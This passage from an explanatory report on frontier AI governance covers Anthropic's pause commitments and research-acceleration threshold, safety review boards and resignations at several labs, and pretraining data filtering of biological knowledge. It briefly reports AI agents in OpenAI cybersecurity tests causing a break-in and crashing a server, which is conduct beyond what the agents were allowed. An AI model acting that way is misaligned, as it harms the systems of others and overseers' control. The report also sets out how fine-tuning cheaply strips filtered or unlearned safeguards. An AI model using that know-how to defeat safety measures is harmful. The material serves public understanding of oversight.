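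This is a good defense against the charge of deceit, and withdrawing a promise openly is better than doing so quietly. But the company still did not keep its commitment. It dropped the pause promise after 29 months because it changed its mind, not because it had met a condition set out in 2023. A similar promise from another lab could be withdrawn in the same way.

In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. If that explanation depends heavily on other companies' models being just as risky, the board and the trust must approve it. The company also sets public safety goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to find more ways around its weapons filters than all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays people to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier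 Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goals are not binding, and none requires the company to refuse anything.

### The delays Anthropic still promises

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, described in Appendix A of its policy. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

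In one scenario, Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company is therefore promising what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", without promising to fall behind.

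In the other scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that the model is safe. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. In a third scenario, where a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

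The appendix does not cover what is probably the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic would then have no clear lead to give up and no uniformly careful group to match, so it would have no commitment to delay. The same is true if it lacks good information about its competitors, which it expects to happen often. Because the commitment requires "clear evidence" about other companies' secret projects, it will rarely apply.

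Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. In November, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He did not say what evidence would convince him. Anthropic can act on such an intention at any time, as its pause on general releases that month showed, but outsiders cannot predict from the intention when the company will stop.

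### Rewording the automated-research threshold

Both promises of delay depend on the threshold for automated AI research, so any change in its wording changes when Anthropic might have to stop. The company has reworded it twice since February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI makes researchers twice as productive or that AI itself improves twice as fast. Doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress, because researchers also need computing power and time for experiments. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the speed of progress, which is the harder condition to meet.

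Under Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, there are two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

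The policy gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year a lab uses 3 times as much computing power and makes its methods 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years of normal progress in one year, which is a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain.

The normal rate is also open to dispute. Anthropic compares current progress both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. If progress once ran at 9 times a year and would by now have slowed to 3 times without AI, but AI has kept it at 9, then AI has doubled the rate of progress, because one year now brings the gains that would otherwise take two (3 × 3 = 9). Progress is still no faster than before, so the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway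 self-improvement, and that a steady pace may stay steady. This reasoning is sensible, but it means that AI could account for half of a lab's progress without crossing the threshold.

Within four months people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold. In August the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the confidential version of that analysis. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain and a factor of 2 an 81-fold gain, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell them apart. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold,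 although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the confidential material, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

Outsiders could not settle the matter because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published without most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had removed it, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. This may well be true, but it means that the evidence needed to apply a threshold about the danger of fast progress cannot be published without risking faster progress.

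On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on any current model. The day before, it had judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has seen. Allowing for expectations was probably wise, because measurements of progress lag behind the research that causes it. Anthropic admitted in the same prospectus that it had previously recognized an acceleration only after it had happened.

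Anthropic did not have to stop when it met the threshold. Its plans for this point include ambitious security research, systematic checks of how its models behave, and detailed logs of its AI development that AI systems search for signs of sabotage. It must also get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important evidence. Anthropic would delay only if one of the scenarios in Appendix A applied. With OpenAI so close, it would struggle to show that no competitor was about to build a similar model.

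On 30 November Amodei offered a small limit of a different kind. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Companies and governments could extend the same idea, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. This rule is easier to check than a capability threshold. Somebody still has to decide which models advance the frontier, but after that an inspector with access to the company's records only has to check dates. During the two weeks Anthropic gives up research help it could use, regardless of its safeguards or what its competitors do.

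Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that keeping to the 14-day wait throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Lifland welcomes the rule partly as practice, but would rather limit the computing power that companies can spend on AI research than rely on capability thresholds. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares Amodei's plans to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85, when the driver ought to stop. In an earlier version of the comparison, the driver slowed to 50.

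## Who can say no inside a lab: review boards, safety officers and trustees

A lab that sets a threshold needs someone to judge whether a model has crossed it and someone who can stop the launch if it has. In most labs these are different people. The staff who know the model best usually give advice, and the executive who decides whether to follow that advice is also responsible for revenue.

### A review from start to finish

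OpenAI is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, but the April 2025 version describes the company's procedure in unusual detail. Each step involves a choice that any lab has to make.

OpenAI first tests a new model and submits the results in a Capabilities Report to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. If the model crosses a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well the protections work and what risk remains. OpenAI normally does this before deployment, when it has already paid to train the model. Reviewers at that stage have a real model to test, whereas reviewers who meet before funding have only a plan to judge.

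Someone also has to decide which projects need a review. OpenAI requires one for any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no earlier report has addressed, and its advisory group decides doubtful cases. A large company with thousands of projects may have to rely on staff to report their own, which has the same weakness as letting biologists classify their own experiments.

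OpenAI's advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The company's executives choose the chair and appoint members for one-year terms. Insiders can work quickly and know which tests were rushed, but they are judging a product their employer wants to sell. Outsiders can be blunter, though they depend on the company for information. Anthropic tries to protect the independence of the outsiders who review some of its Risk Reports. They must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to anyone there. They can publish their criticisms, but they cannot stop a model.

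OpenAI's advisory group cannot block a launch. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Executives can also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster", or hold up a launch by never giving an answer, as it could if launches required its approval.

The argument for limiting a panel to advice is that one accountable person can weigh everything, including benefits outside the panel's remit, and that a slow or overcautious panel cannot paralyze the company. The argument for giving the panel a veto is that an executive who has promised customers a launch date will find reasons to accept the risk. A lab can also let the executive overrule the panel but require written reasons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly follows this approach by requiring the company to document why it considers a model's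 risks acceptable and when that justification might no longer hold.

It also matters which decisions a higher body can overturn. Suppose that reviewers at Northgate, the invented lab, approve a dangerous model 20% of the time, and that its directors, judging independently, make the same mistake equally often. If either group can stop a launch, a dangerous model gets through only when both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. If the directors can also overturn the reviewers' "no", only the directors' judgment counts, and the figure returns to 20%. But if each group also wrongly rejects 20% of safe models, giving both a veto blocks 36% of them. In practice the directors would mostly read what the reviewers had written, so their mistakes would overlap and the second check would catch fewer of the reviewers' mistakes.

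At OpenAI, the chief executive can overrule the advisers' refusal, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. The company keeps a record of the reports, the decision and the reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Anthropic shares the full text of its Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Wide circulation makes it harder for an executive to suppress a warning, although reviewers may write less frankly for a large audience.

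### Review before the money arrives

American review boards for research on people are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, so they may not examine a project that could harm society but puts no volunteer at risk. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes how Stanford University filled this gap with early reviews of its own AI researchers' projects under grants from its institute for human-centered AI.

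Applicants wrote a short statement about the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. The institute judged the proposals on merit, and a faculty panel from several disciplines read the statements for the projects the institute wanted to fund. The panel could question the researchers and ask for changes, and the institute released the money only after the researchers had completed the process.

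The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. It often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, dual use, unrepresentative data and the lack of outside voices in a project. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% thought the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The 58% may be too high, because the respondents had received their grants and were reporting on themselves. Bernstein and colleagues do not report that any project lost its funding.

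The Stanford review is better evidence that researchers will change a plan than that a panel will reject one. It had leverage because it came before anyone had hired staff or promised results, when a change took only a few paragraphs. An AI company has no grants to withhold from its own teams, but it does ration computing power, and it could withhold that from a large training run until reviewers had signed off.

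### Outside advisers at Google and Axon

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on applying its AI principles, which at the time included a pledge not to build weapons. The council could make recommendations but had no power to block anything. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had reviewed any projects.

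The council collapsed in a dispute over its membership, and giving it more power would probably have made that dispute worse. But the episode also showed that a company can end an advisory body it created simply by publishing a blog post.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 with members from fields such as law, computer science and policing. The board published its advice. In June 2019 it recommended against putting face matching on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough and worked less well for some groups than for others. Axon followed the advice and agreed not to sell the feature for the time being, which meant giving up a future product but no existing revenue.

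In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers, and the members voted 8 to 4 against it. A few weeks later, on 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, responded to the killing of 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, by announcing that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. This went far beyond the trial the board had rejected. Axon said on 5 June that it was pausing the project, as nine of the twelve members were resigning.

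Smith maintained that he had wanted to start a public discussion and that a product was still a long way off. The departing members thought he had bypassed them when their advice mattered most. The board's vote had failed to stop the announcement, but public criticism and the resignations helped stop the project within days. This worked partly because the members were well known and Axon had advertised their involvement, though they could resign only once.

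### Reviewers inside Microsoft and Google

Microsoft has run an internal review of "sensitive uses" since 2019. Employees must report a project if it could affect someone's legal status or access to important services, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The company's Office of Responsible AI examines these projects and can set conditions. Microsoft reported in 2024 that it had received more than 900 submissions since the review began, about 300 of them in 2023.

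Those figures show that staff use the process, which cannot be said of Google's council. They do not show how often the process ends in a refusal. Microsoft has described individual cases, such as turning down a California police force that wanted face recognition in its cars and body cameras, but a few examples chosen by the company cannot establish how often it refuses.

Google provides one of the clearest cases of an internal committee rejecting a project. Reuters reported in September 2021 that Google's cloud division had considered helping a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to. After weeks of discussion in 2020, reviewers concluded that the system could reproduce racial and gender bias, and the division turned the work down. Google lost one customer's project and no product of its own, so the stakes were modest.

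Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve their most capable models before release. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without that approval. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

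On paper, this board had more power than Google's council or Axon's advisers because it could approve or reject a launch. But Microsoft had both the model and the search engine, so its engineers could launch without the board's approval. Neither company is known to have imposed a penalty, and the public learned of the breach about a year and a half later from someone who had left.

### Who holds the power now

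OpenAI's strongest check today is its Safety and Security Committee. The company made it an independent oversight committee of the board in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), and chief executive Sam Altman gave up his seat on it that year. It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's authority part of their agreements to let OpenAI restructure. The terms published by Delaware News (2025) allow the committee to halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

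OpenAI's committee does not have to prove that a model has crossed a written limit, which avoids much of the ambiguity in Anthropic's thresholds. OpenAI also cannot quietly abolish the committee the way Google abolished its council, because two state officials have the committee's role in writing.

OpenAI's safety committee is chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the company's. When O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, asked whether the committee had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. He later testified on the question in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice,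 that its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback.

This is the best public evidence of a safety body restraining a frontier lab, but it is limited. Kolter described delays but no cancellations, and the group could not find details of when or why the committee used its powers. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up very much.

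Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can keep up with the company. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public sign that the OpenAI Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee safety. In September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the US government's AI standards center, to its board and the committee. He will attend the company's board meetings without a vote.

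The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 supports the group's doubts. OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. A committee whose members have other jobs can delay a launch scheduled weeks ahead, but only an engineer on duty could have stopped these tests in time.

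OpenAI has since changed its procedure. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company's November 2026 document requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The first review fills a gap, because once staff can use a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The board committee oversees the decisions at each stage, and the Safety Advisory Group "may" check them, which leaves open whether it must. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and the advisory group makes the final decision if employees disagree.

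At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The officer also approves individual model decisions, checks major contracts against the policy and receives reports of violations. Giving one named person this much authority makes responsibility clear, but the officer is a member of staff. When Anthropic filled the post in October 2024, it chose Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who knows the technology as well as anyone but had more to lose than most from a halt.

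Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision after the executives have made it. The company designed the trust so that people with no financial stake in Anthropic could choose a majority of its directors. This gives the trustees great influence over who runs the company but little over an imminent launch. Their only direct veto, which they share with the board, is over Risk Reports that rely heavily on the replaceability argument, the one executives are most likely to find convenient. The trust can also order an outside review, and it has to approve the reviewers.

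Employees can report suspected violations anonymously to the officer or to an executive who does not work under the officer, and they can take complaints about the officer to a director. The board receives a summary every quarter. Anthropic has not published a case in which the board or the trust overturned a decision to proceed.

Google DeepMind discloses the least. Its Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, discusses the long-term risks and benefits of AI as capable as people and makes recommendations. The *Progress Report* does not name the forum's members or describe any model they rejected.

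| | Who reviews | Who decides | Who else can stop a launch | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The Foundation's safety committee and board | Two formal requests for delay |
| **Anthropic** | Staff experts, sometimes with outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, and the trust in one type of case | None by the board or trust |
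| **Google DeepMind** | Launch Review forum | Launch Review forum | Not disclosed | None |

These bodies may refuse few projects because they are ineffective, or because the prospect of a review leads teams to change or drop projects first, as with the US government's 2017 panel on virus experiments. Publishing the number of submissions, delays and refusals each year would help outsiders tell the difference and would reveal few secrets.

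### Resignation as a last resort

An employee who cannot stop a project can still leave and explain why. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026). In a post that soon had more than 115 million views, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, which people often suspect when AI companies talk about extinction.

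Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment science there, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher who stayed, also confirmed that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction.

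David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. It had paused training in August and again in September, which partly supports its reply, but pausing after an accident does not address Robinson's complaint about culture.

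Similar departures had come before. Gizmodo reported that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic earlier in 2026, wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements from frontier labs since 2023, including Coxon's.

On 8 October, Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. If their presence mainly lends respectability to a reckless project and their skills speed it up, leaving removes both. It also frees them to advise governments or do safety research elsewhere. The argument is strongest for people whose objections nobody acts on, and weaker for someone with real authority over a launch or an engineer who might notice the next escape. At OpenAI, executives fill vacancies on the Safety Advisory Group, so they would choose the replacement for any member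 who resigned in protest.

Individual resignations have a poor record of stopping particular projects. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have canceled or delayed a model because Coxon or Robinson left. Resignations have been more effective at informing the public. Coxon's departure led senior staff to state publicly what he said many insiders would admit only in private, and Kokotajlo's departure led Microsoft to admit to the tests in India.

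Employees who resign can only inform others if they are free to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox exposed it. Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

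Employees have far more power when they leave together, but in the clearest example they used that power against the board overseeing the lab. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do so. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The employees won because they acted quickly, had somewhere to go and were nearly impossible to replace. No group of that size has yet threatened to leave in order to stop a model.

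## Leaving an ability out of the model

The most literal way to forgo an ability is to exclude the data a model would learn it from. This is harder to reverse than a board's vote because someone has to train the model further. How well it works depends largely on how much further training is needed to restore the ability.

### How a lab filters its training data

Labs usually try to make a model safe after pretraining, either by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by applying "unlearning" techniques meant to erase dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing techniques with at most several hundred steps of further training. The team, mainly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, instead tried removing dangerous material from the data before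 pretraining.

The researchers first had to define the hazard. To avoid working with instructions for real weapons, they used the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio as a stand-in. WMDP-Bio is a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology. Experts wrote the questions to be related to biological threats but harmless in themselves.

The team then built a filter. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects, and a simple text search looked for those terms in all the training data. About 92% of the training documents passed. The rest went to a small language model that the team had trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Because the search had already cleared most of the documents, this second check used less than 1% as much computing power as training the main model.

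In the strictest version of the filtering, the team skipped the second check and deleted every document the search had flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. This removed some harmless biology, but they preferred deleting too much to missing something.

The researchers then trained new models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. For comparison, they also trained a model on the same amount of unfiltered text. Training from scratch would be the expensive step for a frontier lab, since it cannot apply a filter to a model it has already trained.

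Measuring what the models had lost was difficult because some WMDP-Bio questions can be answered without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test and showed no measurable loss in general knowledge or common sense.

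The team attacked their own models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on chosen text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of hazardous text, over ten times what the best earlier safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles also quickly broke those earlier safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

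### Results from other teams

Three other teams have run similar experiments. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to keep the rest of biology. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that read protein sequences instead of text.

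| | Parameters | Data removed | Targeted ability | Ordinary ability | Effort to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 8.4% of pretraining documents | About chance with options hidden | No measured loss | Resisted up to 10,000 steps |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Not published | Test score fell from 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant loss | Not tested |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Varied, 3% to 50% in one test | Near chance on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology | 13 times as much text as after unlearning |
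| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Up to 4.8% of protein entries | Worse on viral proteins | Almost unchanged | Under $80 |

Anthropic reports a 33% reduction, which is correct but easy to misread. Chance on the test was 25%. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 percentage points above that and the filtered model 5.8, so the filter removed a third of a small amount of knowledge. A larger model would have had more of this knowledge, and the experiment does not show how much of it the filter would have removed.

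Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can do well in testing and badly in use. Their most accurate classifier needed too much computing power to run on the whole collection, so they tried it as a second check on documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered model. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real ones.

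Deleting a whole document because a sentence or two is hazardous also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens, so that a news story mentioning a disease could lose the medical passage and keep the rest. On medical text, their largest model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing power to about one-thirtieth.

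A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered a question about dry lips by suggesting cancer or heart disease. The lab still has to train the model to refuse, and there had been some concern that a model would need knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it. But after the same refusal training, the model trained with individual tokens filtered out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents filtered out could hardly tell medical questions from ordinary ones.

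In both the medical and the protein experiments, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. This is encouraging, because frontier models are far larger than any of the models tested. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. They also found that even small increases in a filter's error rate made filtering much less effective. A lab can compensate by deleting more data, but then the model gets worse at everything else.

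### When anyone can download the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, ban users and correct mistakes. If it publishes the weights (the model's parameters), anyone can switch off the screening and train away the refusals, and the company cannot recall the copies. The model's lack of knowledge is one of the few protections that remain after release, so excluding data from training matters most for these open-weight models.

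The protection is still fairly cheap to remove. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that one of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about ten hours on a single advanced chip and cost roughly $50. O'Brien and colleagues expected the training material to be the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make and a truly hazardous collection might be even harder to assemble. If they are right, exclusion protects better when the missing material is rare or secret than when an attacker can download it.

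An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When the team gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A model with a search engine could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the search engine too, so the model would probably add little. This argument seems weaker for today's agents, which can collect and combine many sources.

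Another technique, called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, did stop the models from using the supplied passages. But no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

Exclusion also has some value for closed models, because neither a user who gets past the safeguards nor a thief who steals the model can extract knowledge it lacks. But companies disclose little about what they exclude. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared in 2025, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out personal data and "not safe for work" content, and says that filters tailored to individual harms will come later. Outsiders cannot tell from such statements whether a company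 has given up a dangerous ability.

### Biological models without certain viruses

Evo 2 is a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, and its partners. It was trained on more than 9 trillion DNA letters from across the living world, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants. The team then published the weights, the code and the training data.

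The exclusion worked as intended. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the genomes of the excluded viruses, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with the effects that laboratories had measured. On human and bacterial proteins, it was competitive with leading models of its kind.

ESM3-open, which designs proteins, has a similar gap. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the model's developers removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM3-open became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly worse for other proteins.

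Researchers have since shown that outsiders can restore at least part of what these exclusions remove. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, then tested its predictions about mutations in a virus absent from its training data. The restored ability was weak, with the model scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An existing specialized tool scored 0.8.

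How much retraining an attacker would need depends on how closely the viruses in the training data are related to the ones the attacker wants predictions for. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on some viruses quickly improved Evo 2's predictions for close relatives, but helped much less with more distant ones. It also found that Evo 2 held some useful information about viruses before any retraining, presumably because it had learned patterns from other organisms that apply to viruses too.

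Neither team could compare Evo 2 with a version that had never been filtered. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training filtered and unfiltered models of the same size. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The filter was therefore selective, but further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size and could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

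These estimates don't include the work of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein data is already public. The tests also measured predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to make a dangerous virus. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that excluding data slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them, and warns that language models can now help people remove such safeguards.

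Someone who wants a model of viruses may not have to undo an exclusion. ESM-2, an earlier protein model with published weights, was trained without this kind of exclusion. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* deliberately included sequences from human pathogens. It describes its models as much less risky than Evo because they analyze sequences and do not generate whole new ones. On the four-question test, the Evo 2 developers gave up an ability that was within their reach and had value, since Black and colleagues note that a model without knowledge of viruses is less useful for designing vaccines. But others already supplied part of the ability they had withheld.

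Maiwald and colleagues reach the more hopeful conclusion that restricting access to new data on the most dangerous viruses might limit what anyone's model can learn. Their models needed examples from a family of viruses to perform well on that family, and did not generalize easily from other families. But restrictions would not affect data already in circulation.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out than virology

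Filtering training data works best for keeping facts out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a precise scientific fact appears in a small share of documents, and a model that isn't trained on them has no other way to learn it. A general tendency, such as using abusive language, does not depend on particular documents. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behavior, perhaps because a model must be trained on some abusive text to recognize abuse.

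Most of the skill of hacking is ordinary programming. To attack a program, a hacker reads its code, finds a mistake, works out what would trigger it and writes something that does. A programmer who fixes the same mistake goes through most of the same steps. If a lab deleted every hacking tutorial and catalog of known flaws from the training data, the model would learn fewer tricks but could probably still find new flaws. To prevent that, the lab would have to remove so much material about code and its errors that the model could hardly program, and programming is a large part of what customers pay for. Models also improve at programming through reinforcement learning, where there may be no hazardous document to delete.

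The underlying problem, as Rathi and Radford describe it, is that a filter finds text about a subject, but the lab wants to remove any text that improves the ability, and some of that text may never mention the subject. Northgate's author-identifying model is an extreme case. It could have learned about style from nearly any text it was trained on, so there would be no sensible way to filter the ability out.

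Modular pretraining may get around part of this problem. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a model divided into a general part and several removable modules. Training on virology text updates only the virology module, and deleting that module afterwards removes the knowledge about as well as filtering the text out of the training data would have. With four modules, a single training run yields 16 possible versions of the model, so a vetted laboratory could use one with virology while the public uses one without.

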